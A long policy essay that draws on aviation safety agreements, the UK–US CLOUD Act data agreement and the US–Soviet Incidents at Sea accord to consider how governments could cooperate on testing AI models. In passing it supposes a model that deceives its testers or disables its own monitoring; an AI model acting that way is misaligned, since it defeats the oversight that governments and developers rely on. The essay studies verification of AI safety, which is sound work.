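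India's case is harder to guard against, because its Parliament passed the liability law after the agreement had entered into force and did so without breaking it. The rule that internal law cannot excuse a breach therefore did not help. Similarly, an AI agreement might give each government's testing institute access to the other country's models, and a later privacy or liability law might make developers afraid to hand them over. Testing would then stop even though both governments had kept the agreement. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing on who pays if a test causes damage, and by requiring each government to consult the other before it changes a law that affects the work. Neither clause would stop a parliament from passing such a law after a disaster like Bhopal, but the other government would at least learn of the problem while legislators could still amend the bill.

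## Aviation safety agreements: US–EU and US–China

Under the nuclear agreement, American officials visited Chinese reactors to see the material themselves. Aviation regulators often rely on a foreign regulator's findings instead, as two AI safety institutes would have to do to accept each other's model tests. An airliner designed in one country flies in many others, and each government is responsible for the aircraft on its register. Certification would be slow and expensive if every regulator repeated every test, but without any repeat testing, one regulator's mistake could endanger passengers wherever the aircraft flies.

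The United States has separate binding executive agreements with the EU and China that set how far each side's aviation regulator relies on the other's. The EU agreement is used on a large scale. The Chinese agreement formally grants similar rights, but the American regulator still plans to recheck much of what its Chinese counterpart approves.

### The US–EU agreement

The United States and the European Community, the EU's legal predecessor, signed their aviation safety agreement in Brussels on 30 June 2008. It entered into force on 1 May 2011, according to European Sources Online, after the EU had completed its approval procedure. It replaced older agreements that the United States had with 15 member states.

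The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community*, published with later changes by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), names the FAA as the American regulator and what is now called the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) as the European one. Under Article 4, each side "shall accept" the other regulator's findings and approvals on the terms set out in the annexes, which are also binding. Neither side has to accept the other's safety standards. An American manufacturer selling in Europe still has to meet European rules, but the FAA can do much of the checking.

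The US–EU agreement is a framework with annexes, and each layer has its own procedure for changes. To amend the main text, both sides must complete their domestic approval procedures and exchange diplomatic notes, which takes years. In August 2014, the European Commission asked for a mandate to extend the agreement to new areas, in a document that the Council of the European Union's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the Commission to negotiate an amendment* (2023) later made public. The EU's Official Journal published the resulting legislation in January 2018 (European Sources Online, 2018).

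The annexes are easier to change because a Bilateral Oversight Board can amend them or adopt new ones without going back to either legislature. The FAA and the European Commission chair the Board together, and EASA and the national aviation authorities also attend. Each side has one vote, and decisions need consensus. The Board also settles disputes, sets up technical working groups and discusses draft laws.

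The two regulators themselves revise the technical procedures below the annexes. They signed the first revision in 2011 and the seventh in 2023, and the FAA's web page *US-EU Safety Agreement* lists a further amendment effective from June 2025. The revisions have gradually led the regulators to rely more on each other. The sixth, signed in September 2017, required each regulator to accept all the other's repair designs and removed the last restrictions on accepting equipment built to common technical standards, according to Aviation Today's *EASA, FAA Sign Reach Milestone in Validation Improvement Road Map* (2017). The regulators allowed six months to train their staff before it took effect.

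An AI agreement would need something similar for its testing methods. The drawback is that legislators approve the main text but do not vote on most later changes. This is easier to accept in aviation, where those changes concern things like repair designs, than it would be in AI, where a change to a test could determine whether a model is judged safe enough to release.

#### When the regulators disagree

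Under Article 17, the regulators first try to resolve a disagreement themselves and can then refer it to the Board. Either government can also ask for consultations, which must begin within 45 days. No court or arbitrator has a role. If consultations fail to settle a dispute over findings, either side can give written reasons and suspend acceptance of the disputed findings 30 days later (Article 18). Approvals from before the suspension stay valid, so airlines can keep flying aircraft they have already bought.

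This remedy is better designed than what the general law of treaties provides. A government can stop relying on the one kind of finding it distrusts without having to prove a material breach, and the rest of the agreement continues. The remedy has some force because manufacturers on the other side lose time and money when a foreign regulator starts repeating tests. Either government can leave the agreement altogether by giving only 60 days' notice.

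Under Article 15, a government that sees an immediate danger keeps its right to take "all appropriate and immediate measures" for safety without waiting for these procedures, provided it informs the other side within 15 days of acting. It can also change its own rules, even if the other side objects during consultations.

The regulators can also check each other's work. Each may take part in the other's internal quality inspections (Article 7), and each must help the other get access to the companies it supervises (Article 13). They exchange accident information on request, subject to their own laws, and must protect trade secrets. Verification by colleagues who do the same job is probably less threatening than inspection by a rival's diplomats or soldiers.

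### From American approval to Chinese approval

The US–China agreement is much shorter. It was signed in Washington on 20 October 2005 and took effect the same day. According to the FAA's *Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, the parties resolve disagreements by consultation, and either can leave on 60 days' notice. There is no joint board. Under the agreement, the FAA and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) were to study each other's systems and write detailed procedures for each field in which they found those systems compatible enough.

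The US and China did not have procedures under their agreement for the design and manufacture of aircraft until 2017, though an older and narrower arrangement covered some trade in the meantime. The new procedures followed a joint review of the two certification systems that lasted several years (FAA, 2018). The EU took almost three years to bring its agreement with the US into force but could then use it, while the US–China agreement was in force at once but took twelve years to produce these procedures.

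The FAA's *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (2017) sets out the steps to follow when, for example, an American company designs a satellite antenna for the roof of a Boeing 737 and wants to sell it to Chinese airlines.

1. The FAA checks the design against American rules and issues a certificate for a major change to an existing aircraft.
2. It then decides whether China needs to approve the design separately. Minor changes by an aircraft's own manufacturer and many repairs need no application, because each regulator accepts the other's approval automatically. The antenna does need one.
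3. The FAA sends the CAAC an application with the drawings, the manuals, a checklist of the rules and evidence of interest from Chinese customers. The CAAC acknowledges it within 10 working days and has 30 working days to ask for anything missing.
4. Both regulators look for any of 15 "safety elements", such as an exemption from a standard or a new use of a known technology. If they find none, the CAAC issues its approval within 35 working days of accepting the application as complete and receiving its fee, without any technical review.
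5. If they find one, the CAAC writes a work plan saying what it will examine and how closely. It has to justify anything it adds later, and the FAA can hold it to the plan.
6. The FAA certifies that the antenna meets the Chinese rules, and the CAAC issues its own approval.

The sixth step is the most important for AI. The American regulator checks an American product against Chinese law and certifies the result. If the two countries disagree about what a rule means, the interpretation of the country that made the rule prevails. Neither country has to adopt the other's standards or give up the final decision.

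After approval, the FAA has to tell the CAAC about any unsafe condition it discovers, and the CAAC decides what Chinese airlines must do about it.

### How equal the US–China arrangement is

On paper, the arrangement is close to equal. Each side can submit every type of product to the other, from balloons to large airliners. China had begun to develop an industry in replacement parts for other companies' aircraft and wanted the United States to accept them, according to AVM Magazine. The 2017 procedures provide for each side to accept certain parts of this kind automatically, though parts for aircraft designed in a third country face restrictions.

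The FAA keeps a list of areas in which it does not yet rely on the CAAC, and being on this list is one of the 15 safety elements. In the FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017), the list includes every certificate for modifying a large airliner. An identical antenna from a Chinese company would therefore need a technical review in the United States, even if the American version was accepted in China without one. For whole airliners, the list covers all the rules on flight characteristics and electrical wiring, and most of those on engine installation and equipment.

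The CAAC also has a list for American products, which the regulators show only to companies preparing an application. But Chinese airlines fly hundreds of Boeings, while no American airline flies a Chinese airliner. The FAA has certified a small Chinese turboprop, the Y-12. It also observed how the CAAC applied its own rules when certifying a regional jet, the ARJ21, a process regulators call shadow certification, but this did not lead to American approval of the jet.

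The CAAC can get an area removed from the list by showing that the FAA has found few errors in its work, and repeated errors can lead to new areas being added. This rule is fair, but the CAAC can build such a record only if manufacturers apply to the FAA. COMAC, the state-owned Chinese manufacturer, has reportedly not applied for FAA approval of its C919, a competitor to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 (HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定*, a Hong Kong news report of January 2026). Until it does, the FAA has little reason to shorten the list.

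#### The C919 in Europe

COMAC turned to Europe instead. The EU and China signed their own aviation safety agreement in May 2019, and the CAAC certified the C919 in September 2022. EASA has not accepted that certificate as sufficient. Its test pilots flew the aircraft in China for months, in tests that included deliberate spins and stalls. They found "no major hardware risks", according to unnamed sources quoted in *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026). The flights were the third of four stages in EASA's process, which its director said in 2025 could take three to six years in total.

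*Beyond Western Validation* (Wu, 2026) still described European approval as years away in November 2026. Chinese-made jets were by then flying to 12 countries outside mainland China, so COMAC can do without European approval in some markets. But an executive of Malaysia Airlines' parent company said that Western certification would improve the C919's chances (Chen, 2026, *China's C919 on Malaysia Airlines' radar, but Western certification preferred*), which suggests that foreign airlines value a second regulator's judgment.

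One reason may be that the Chinese state both runs the CAAC and owns COMAC, the C919's manufacturer. The C919 is a prestige project of the national leadership, so a CAAC official who found a serious flaw would have to delay an aircraft that his superiors want to sell.

The US–China procedures do not mention independence. The FAA may list an area only if it lacks experience with Chinese products or has evidence of past errors. In effect, each regulator judges the other by whether its findings prove correct when checked, which is easier to determine than whether it is free from political pressure. This probably works for routine approvals. It works less well if a regulator is reliable on most products but yields to pressure on the few that matter politically, since a good record on antennas is weak evidence of how it will handle those.

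China's aviation record shows that a state regulator can be good at preventing accidents and still withhold what a foreign partner needs to learn from one. Chinese airlines had no fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022, a better record than that of many countries with more independent regulators. Then a China Eastern Boeing 737 crashed, killing all 132 people on board. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, or an interim statement on each anniversary. China published interim statements in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2025, when the CAAC reportedly refused a request for information, saying that disclosure could endanger national security.

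### The test of the 737 MAX

The most serious failure under these agreements came from the American side. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8s crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boursorama's *Et de deux... Boeing obtient la certification du 737 MAX 10* attributes the crashes to design problems, in particular the anti-stall software, MCAS. A faulty reading from a single sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual.

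EASA had approved the aircraft in 2017 after the FAA certified it. But the FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees, as American law allows, so foreign regulators that relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing. Both aviation agreements require the partner to treat findings by such delegates much like the regulator's own. An international panel that included European and Chinese regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

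The second 737 MAX crash happened on 10 March 2019. China grounded its fleet of nearly 100 MAX aircraft the next day. The FAA said on 11 March that the MAX was airworthy and on 12 March that it saw no basis for a grounding. EASA still suspended MAX flights that evening. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

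| Regulator | Grounded the 737 MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| CAAC (China) | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| EASA (EU) | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| FAA (United States) | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

Regulators normally follow the lead of the country that designed the aircraft. For the 737 MAX, EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself, and it reviewed systems well beyond MCAS. EASA pilots flew their own tests in Vancouver in September 2020. When EASA cleared the aircraft, it allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by cutting the power to it, and temporarily banned some high-precision approaches. EASA took ten weeks longer than the FAA and its conditions differed only modestly from the American ones, but the differences came from its own analysis.

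China took more than a year longer than the United States to clear the MAX to fly again, and its airlines did not resume passenger flights on it until January 2023. The CAAC had set its own conditions, including clear conclusions about the causes of the crashes. But the wait also coincided with a trade war and then a pandemic that sharply reduced air travel in China, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much of the delay was due to safety concerns.

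Both agreements allowed these actions. Article 15 of the US–EU agreement covers the emergency grounding. It also lets each side set its own level of safety, which is probably the best legal basis for EASA's separate review. Under the US–China procedures, the importing regulator has the final say over aircraft on its register. It "should" consult the other regulator before ordering action alone, but that wording is too weak to make China's overnight grounding a breach. The same freedom would protect a regulator that kept a foreign aircraft on the ground for commercial or political reasons, as long as it described them as safety concerns.

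A regulator can rely on a foreign counterpart in normal times because it is free to stop within hours if something goes wrong. Without that right, EASA would have had to choose in March 2019 between breaking the agreement and letting people board an aircraft it considered unsafe, and it would have been much more reluctant to accept American findings in the first place.

The crisis ended neither agreement, but trust in American findings fell. In January 2021 EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency would examine American projects more closely and make more of its own assessments. The FAA also tightened its supervision of Boeing. It certified the MAX 7 only in August 2026, more than eight years after the aircraft's first flight, and the MAX 10 later that year.

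### What AI testing could borrow

AI safety institutes could use several parts of this system. The American institute, CAISI, could test an American model against British criteria, as the FAA tests American aircraft against foreign rules, so the two countries would not need identical standards. Each institute could keep a list of the areas in which it does not yet rely on the other's results. Britain might accept American results on cyberattacks but repeat the tests on biological weapons, and remove an area from its list once its own results had matched the American ones often enough. The UK–US memorandum provides for joint testing but has no rule for when one institute can accept the other's results.

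The agreement should also require each institute to state in its reports which tests it ran itself. AI developers do much of the safety testing of their own models, just as Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's work. If an institute passes on a developer's results as its own, a foreign partner may believe that two organisations have checked a model when only the developer has.

Other features would be much harder to copy. One is that aviation regulators accept each other's approvals, while neither CAISI nor the British institute issues any. An aircraft without a certificate cannot lawfully carry passengers, so manufacturers want foreign regulators to review it. An AI developer can usually offer a model in another country without anyone's permission, so it has less reason to submit the model to either institute.

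AI also lacks shared standards. US and EU regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can estimate whether a design meets that target because they have decades of data on how parts fail. No government has a comparable figure for how often a model may deceive its testers, and nobody would know how to measure it. Aviation's bilateral agreements also rest on the Chicago Convention of 1944, which commits almost every state to minimum standards and to investigating accidents. Two governments negotiating over AI would have to write those commitments themselves.

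AI models also change more often than certified aircraft designs, which stay fixed until a regulator accepts a modification. Developers update their models every few weeks, and a change in the tools a model can use may matter more than a change in the model itself. The first entry on the FAA's list for China applies to every product and covers any technology that is new to the FAA. Under a similar rule for AI, the most advanced models would nearly always need a fresh review, and these are the models an agreement would be meant to cover. Mutual acceptance might therefore save work mainly on older or less capable systems.

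Grounding would also be less effective for AI. An airline can park its MAX jets, and a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. But once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone with a copy can keep running it. An AI agreement would therefore need to do more of its checking before release than aviation does.

During the twelve years between the US–China agreement and the 2017 procedures, the FAA watched the CAAC at work before relying on any of its findings. This suggests how two governments that distrust each other might begin cooperating on AI. American and Chinese testers could do something similar with published models, which neither side needs the other's permission to examine. They could test the same model separately and then compare results to learn how far they could trust each other's methods. Neither side would have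 to open a laboratory or show the other an unreleased system.

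## The UK–US agreement on access to electronic data

Under the aviation agreements, a company deals mainly with the regulator in its own country. Under the agreement on electronic data that Britain and the United States signed in October 2019, officials in either country can demand a suspect's messages directly from a company in the other, such as an American technology company or a British phone company. An AI safety agreement would also have to reach private firms.

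The data agreement is binding and entered into force on 3 October 2022. Each government promises that its own law will let companies comply with the other's orders, but the agreement does not itself compel any company to hand over data.

### What the CLOUD Act requires of a partner

American companies hold much of the world's email and stored files, and American law generally forbids them to give the content to a foreign government. Breaking such a ban, known as a blocking statute, can be a felony. Foreign police had to ask the US government for help under mutual legal assistance treaties, and the Justice Department then went to an American court on their behalf. This could take up to two years, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. And UK Sign Landmark Cross-Border Data Access Agreement*. Drawing on 13 years as a Google director, Salgado (2025) told Congress in *Written Testimony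 of Richard Salgado* that some governments reacted by harassing or arresting company staff, or by considering laws that would force companies to store data locally.

The bans also protect people. If Iran ordered Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email, to use Salgado's example, Microsoft could reply that American law prohibits it. Congress therefore kept the bans when it passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act) in March 2018. The Act lifts them one country at a time, for governments that have an executive agreement with the United States. The attorney general, with the agreement of the secretary of state, must first certify that:

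- The partner's law, and the way officials apply it, gives robust protection to privacy and civil liberties. The attorney general considers its cybercrime laws, its respect for human rights and the rule of law, and the limits on its surveillance agencies.
- The partner has procedures to limit what it collects, keeps and shares about Americans.
- The agreement creates no obligation for companies to be able to decrypt data, and no obstacle to their doing so.
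- Orders concern serious crime, identify a specific person or account, and are subject to review by a judge or another independent authority. American authorities get reciprocal access.

Courts cannot review the certification. Congress has 180 days to block the agreement by a joint resolution, which the president can veto, as *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement* explains. The procedure for nuclear trade agreements is similar.

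Attorney General William Barr certified the British agreement on 27 November 2019. According to IELR Blog, Congress had been fully notified by 10 January 2020, so the agreement could have taken effect that July. Congress did not block it, but the two governments took another two years to bring it into force, probably in part because each had to approve the other's procedures for avoiding targets the agreement forbids.

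The attorney general must review the certification every five years and report to Congress, and the Justice Department completed the first renewal in November 2024. The agreement has a separate five-year term that runs from its entry into force, so the two governments have until October 2027 to extend it, if they have not already done so.

### The British statutes

The British government laid the agreement before Parliament in October 2019, but because the UK has a dualist system, the new powers had to come from two domestic statutes. The Crime (Overseas Production Orders) Act 2019 lets a Crown Court judge order a company abroad to produce stored data if a suitable international agreement exists. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets ministers issue interception warrants to foreign companies, and lets British companies intercept messages for a foreign government under an agreement that ministers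 have designated. Ministers designated the American agreement under both Acts in 2020.

*First Insights Into the U.S.-U.K. CLOUD Act Agreement* (Salgado, 2025) examines the Justice Department's 2024 report to Congress. In the report, the department complained that some British companies were reluctant to answer American requests because they feared liability under British data protection law. It also thought the British government had done little to reassure them. Parliament addressed the problem in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which recognises a request under the agreement as a lawful ground for handling personal data.

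Britain had promised in Article 3 that its law would permit companies to comply, but the companies' lawyers still had doubts two years after the agreement took effect. Before an AI agreement takes effect, each government should ask its developers' lawyers which other laws might stop the developers from sharing information.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, suspects a man in Manchester of importing cocaine and wants to read his messages on an American service as he sends them.

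1. The agency applies for a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act. A minister must approve it, and so must a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews such warrants. British law governs the order, but the agreement adds minimum standards. For instance, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.
2. The Home Office's Investigatory Powers Unit checks that the man is not someone the agreement protects. It certifies in writing that the order complies, and sends it to the company. Police cannot send orders themselves, according to The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies*. The Home Office does not have to tell the US government, as Covington's *U.S. and U.K. Sign CLOUD Act Agreement* (2019) points out.
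3. Because the order invokes the agreement, the American ban on disclosure does not apply. The company can lawfully intercept the messages and send them to the Home Office.
4. If the company believes the agreement does not cover the order, perhaps because the account belongs to an American, it objects to the Home Office first. If that fails, it can go to the US Justice Department. If the department agrees with the company, the agreement no longer applies to the order and the American ban returns.
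5. If the company simply refuses, it breaks no American law, and the agreement gives Britain no right to have an American court enforce the order.

If a company refuses an order, Britain can still pursue it in British courts. Under the agreement, published by the Department of Justice as *Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom*, "any legal effect" of an order comes solely from the law of the issuing state. A large company with staff and customers in Britain has good reason to take such an order seriously, but a small one with no British business may not. British police can still seek stored data through a legal assistance request, though Salgado notes that this route is not available for wiretaps.

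The agreement works because British law already required companies to hand over the data, but American law blocked them from doing so. In AI safety, by contrast, American law probably already allows a developer to share most of its test records with the AI Security Institute, apart from technical details under export controls, but no British law requires it to. Lifting legal barriers would therefore help mainly with developers who already wanted to cooperate.

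### Differences that neither side would give up

Neither government wanted the other to use the agreement to spy on its people, but they define their people differently. Britain may not target anyone in the United States, or American citizens and permanent residents anywhere. The United States may not target anyone in Britain, but British citizens elsewhere are not protected. So neither government may use the agreement to target an American living in London, but an American order could target a Briton living in Spain.

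The rules also block obvious ways around these limits. Neither government may issue an order at the other's request, or target a permitted person to learn about a protected one. If Britain collects an American's messages by accident, it must seal, separate or delete whatever is irrelevant to a serious crime or a threat to life. It may pass the contents to American authorities only if the messages relate to significant harm, such as terrorism or child exploitation.

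The two countries disagree about the death penalty, which Britain has abolished, and about speech. British law makes it a crime to send grossly offensive messages or stir up racial hatred, while the US Constitution protects much of what those laws punish. The negotiators did not try to settle either disagreement. Under Article 8, the United States must get British permission before prosecutors use data obtained under the agreement as evidence in a case where they seek the death penalty. Britain must get American permission before using such data as evidence in a way that raises free speech concerns. A letter attached to the agreement lists British offences that may raise these concerns, including encouraging terrorism, and the United States can add others without British consent.

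In a separate case in March 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the home secretary had acted unlawfully by giving American prosecutors evidence about an alleged member of an Islamic State cell without an assurance that he would not face execution. The United States later gave that assurance. Article 8 requires each government to ask before using such data as evidence in court, but it may not stop investigators from using the data to find other evidence.

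Britain was less successful over Guantanamo Bay, where the United States holds terrorism suspects in military detention. The United States agreed to tell Britain if it intended to use the agreement to get evidence against detainees there, but did not agree to ask for permission.

Negotiators of an AI safety agreement could adopt the permission rule. Britain might share its tests of whether a model helps people design biological weapons, on condition that the United States gets British permission before using them in military research. The two governments could do this without first agreeing on a common policy on military AI.

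### Why Britain sends far more requests

Between October 2022 and October 2024, Britain sent American companies 20,142 requests, and the United States sent British companies 63. Salgado takes these figures from the Justice Department's report to Congress. Britain made all but 37 of its requests under the Investigatory Powers Act, mostly for wiretaps. All but one of the American requests sought stored data.

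The imbalance of about 320 to 1 mostly reflects where the data is. People in Britain use American email and messaging services, while most British providers are phone companies whose customers are in Britain. The agreement also bars the United States from targeting people in Britain, so it cannot target most of those customers.

Britain said the data had contributed directly to 368 arrests and the seizure of 3.5 tons of illegal drugs in the first half of 2024. The Justice Department did not report how many of the 20,142 requests produced anything useful. The agreement did not bring the reduction in the department's workload that Congress had hoped for, because Britain kept sending legal assistance requests at the same rate as before. Most of the orders under the agreement were for wiretaps that Britain could not have requested through legal assistance.

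The figures also show that each government can check little of what the other does. The two governments must periodically review compliance and exchange annual totals, but American officials do not see individual British orders unless someone raises a problem. Companies can object to orders, and Google publishes figures that broadly match the official ones, but a company usually cannot tell whether the facts behind a British warrant are true. Salgado complains that outsiders cannot know how many Americans' communications the wiretaps have collected.

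### The order to Apple

In January 2025 the Home Office served Apple with a secret technical capability notice concerning iCloud, Apple's online storage. Such a notice, issued under the Investigatory Powers Act, orders a company to keep or build the ability to give data to the authorities. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read those users' files even when it receives a warrant. In February, after The Washington Post reported the order, Apple withdrew the feature in Britain.

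According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office 'backdoor' seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users' data*, a filing in Apple's legal challenge described the obligations as applying to iCloud users worldwide. British agencies would still have needed a warrant to read anyone's data, and the notice did not allow them to collect it in bulk. The Home Office argues that it needs such powers to fight terrorism and child abuse, and that the law contains strict safeguards. Apple argues that any way in for the police would weaken everyone else's security.

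Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, called the order "effectively a foreign cyberattack waged through political means" in a letter quoted in Engadget's *US lawmakers respond to the UK's Apple encryption backdoor request*. Wyden drafted a bill that would bar partner governments from demanding changes to the encryption of American products. In April 2025 Biggs and Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, asked the attorney general to end the agreement and negotiate a new one, according to The Star's *Two US lawmakers urge White House to end UK data treaty* (2025). Salgado opposed ending it and proposed making cybersecurity a protected national interest like free speech.

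#### Whether Britain broke the agreement

Padilla and Lofgren (2025), two Democrats in Congress, asked the attorney general whether Britain had breached the "terms or spirit" of the agreement. Britain probably did not breach the terms. The CLOUD Act prevents an agreement from creating a duty to decrypt, but Britain relied on its own statute, and Article 11 does not affect each side's other legal powers.

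A better argument rests on Article 3, which requires each government to tell the other about legal changes that significantly affect the protection of data. In 2024 Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act to let the Home Office order companies to give it advance notice of changes to their products. But the Justice Department knew about these amendments when it renewed the certification and concluded that they did not directly affect the CLOUD Act's criteria.

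The complaint about the spirit of the agreement is stronger. Congress had hoped that easier access to data would discourage governments from imposing surveillance laws on American companies. If Apple had made the backups readable, Britain could have used the agreement to collect them.

No court can settle such a dispute, because Article 12 excludes courts and other third parties. If talks fail, either government can declare that the agreement no longer covers a whole category of orders. The United States could have used this power to exclude orders for iCloud backups. Either government can also leave the agreement with one month's notice. There is no public sign that the United States took either step, but it could credibly have threatened both, because Britain used the agreement much more than the United States did.

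#### The position in 2026

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said Britain had dropped its demand. *Why Apple is challenging UK govt's demand for access* (Singh, August 2026) reports that Britain later issued a new notice covering only users in Britain, and that Apple challenged it. American pressure therefore seems to have narrowed the demand without changing British policy on encryption.

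The secrecy is also in dispute. In a letter, Senator Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson told the British tribunal hearing the case that Britain had let Apple brief the attorney general and the vice president but not Congress (Office of Senator Wyden, 2026). On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the British government had given Apple a notice, rejecting the government's argument that even confirming this would damage national security. Martin (2026) noted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that officials had refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years.

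The same thing could happen with AI. While cooperating on tests, one government could secretly order a foreign developer to change a model or weaken its safeguards, and forbid the developer to tell anyone. Two governments that want to prevent this should state in their agreement that a developer may always tell its own government, including the legislature, about such an order.

### Australia and the European Union

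The United States has concluded only one other CLOUD Act agreement, with Australia. It was signed in December 2021 and entered into force on 31 January 2024, according to BSA (2025), a software industry group. Australia passed its own statute on international production orders in 2021 to make the agreement work. In June 2025 Salgado thought the agreement was not yet fully operational, and companies' published figures showed that Australia used it much less than Britain used its own. Australia can also issue technical capability notices, but its law forbids any that would make a company build a systemic weakness into its encryption. A dispute like the one over Apple therefore seems less likely there.

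Talks with the EU have gone much more slowly. They began in 2019 and resumed in March 2023, but for the EU, the Department of Justice's *CLOUD Act Resources* lists only announcements of negotiations. The EU has 27 criminal justice systems, and the attorney general would have to be satisfied with each one that could send orders. Any agreement would also have to satisfy the EU's Court of Justice, which rejected a draft EU–Canada agreement on passenger data.

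In August 2026, the EU began to apply a similar system among its own members. An authority in one member state can send an order to a company in another, but in some cases it must also notify the government there, which has ten days to object. Salgado suggests that the United States adopt something like this for CLOUD Act orders. The process would be somewhat slower, but American officials would no longer depend on companies to tell them about a questionable order.

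### A partner the United States would not certify

China could not qualify under the CLOUD Act as it stands. The attorney general would have to certify that Chinese law protects civil liberties and that an independent authority reviews orders, but in 2017 the president of China's Supreme People's Court publicly told judges to resist the idea of judicial independence. China also has its own blocking statute, the Data Security Law, which bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

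CSIS's *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements* argues that the United States should conclude agreements with more countries, and Salgado, who co-wrote it, accepts that some would need "more nuanced terms". For AI, Congress could write a narrower statute covering only safety information and excluding users' messages and personal data. A report that a model had disabled its own monitoring would not help a government find a dissident, so the quality of Chinese courts would matter much less.

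The report could help a government attack or copy the model. The attorney general would then have to certify that China would keep the report secret and not exploit it, and few would sign that. Direct orders from China to an American developer are therefore unrealistic, as are American orders to a Chinese one.

Each developer could instead report to its own government, which could remove sensitive details before passing the report to the other government. Neither government would then have to vouch for the other's courts. But each would depend on the other's honesty about what its companies had reported, unless the agreement provided for some inspection of developers.

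## US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements: Incidents at Sea and New START

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, agreed to different levels of checking for warships and nuclear missiles. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, an executive agreement, sets rules for naval crews and provides no inspections. New START, a 2010 treaty approved by both the US Senate and the Russian parliament, limited long-range nuclear weapons and let each side's officers count warheads on the other's missiles. It expired in February 2026, three years after Russia stopped applying most of it. The naval agreement appears to still be in force.

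### Rules for crews at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and crews sometimes blocked the other ship's path or aimed guns at it. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and John Warner, who became secretary of the Navy in 1972, negotiated the Incidents at Sea agreement for the American side. It took effect when it was signed on 25 May 1972, according to the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*.

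The main rules cover how crews behave near the other side's forces outside territorial waters:

- Ships keep far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision, and a ship that is shadowing another must not hinder or endanger it.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. They also do not shine searchlights at a ship's bridge or launch objects towards it.
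- Pilots use great caution when they approach. They may not practise attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them.
- Ships exercising with submerged submarines signal that the submarines are there.

Soviet negotiators wanted the Incidents at Sea agreement to set fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so commanders have to judge for themselves what distance is safe. This makes a violation easier to dispute, though no single distance would have suited both a tugboat and an aircraft carrier.

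The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) lists the duty to use agreed signals for "signalling operations and intentions". The civilian code of signals had few phrases for naval work, so the two navies added their own. "IR 1" means that a ship is engaged in oceanographic operations, and "IR 2" means that it is towing survey equipment. A captain can use these signals to explain an unusual manoeuvre within seconds to someone who speaks a different language.

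Under the Incidents at Sea agreement, each side should normally give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies report incidents to each other through the naval attachés in the two capitals and meet once a year to review how the agreement is working. At their first meeting, they noticed that it did not protect civilian ships, and in May 1973 the governments added a protocol banning simulated attacks on those ships.

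#### The review of 1980

The annual review came under strain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the American landing ship *Harlan County* was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days, then two more. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow in May. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, objected that the Soviet Union could treat postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. He also pointed out that the review was where the United States could seek redress for violations.

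The Americans went to Moscow and raised the incidents, though they declined the usual lavish entertainment outside the capital. Their hosts kept reminding them that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan. Both delegations were mostly naval officers with the same practical problem, which probably helped them keep it separate from the wider dispute.

#### Whether incidents fell

The best evidence that the agreement changed behaviour comes from Navy Secretary John Lehman, who said in 1983 that it had "worked very well". According to Winkler, Lehman said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, the practice stopped. The United States also changed its procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters joined up with their bombers. Lehman added that incidents were much less frequent than in the 1960s.

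But Lehman oversaw one of the two navies, and neither navy seems to have published a full yearly count. Some of the decline might have happened anyway, as relations improved in the early 1970s and Soviet crews gained experience on the open ocean. His account of specific practices stopping after specific complaints is more convincing than the general trend because it suggests how the agreement could have caused the change.

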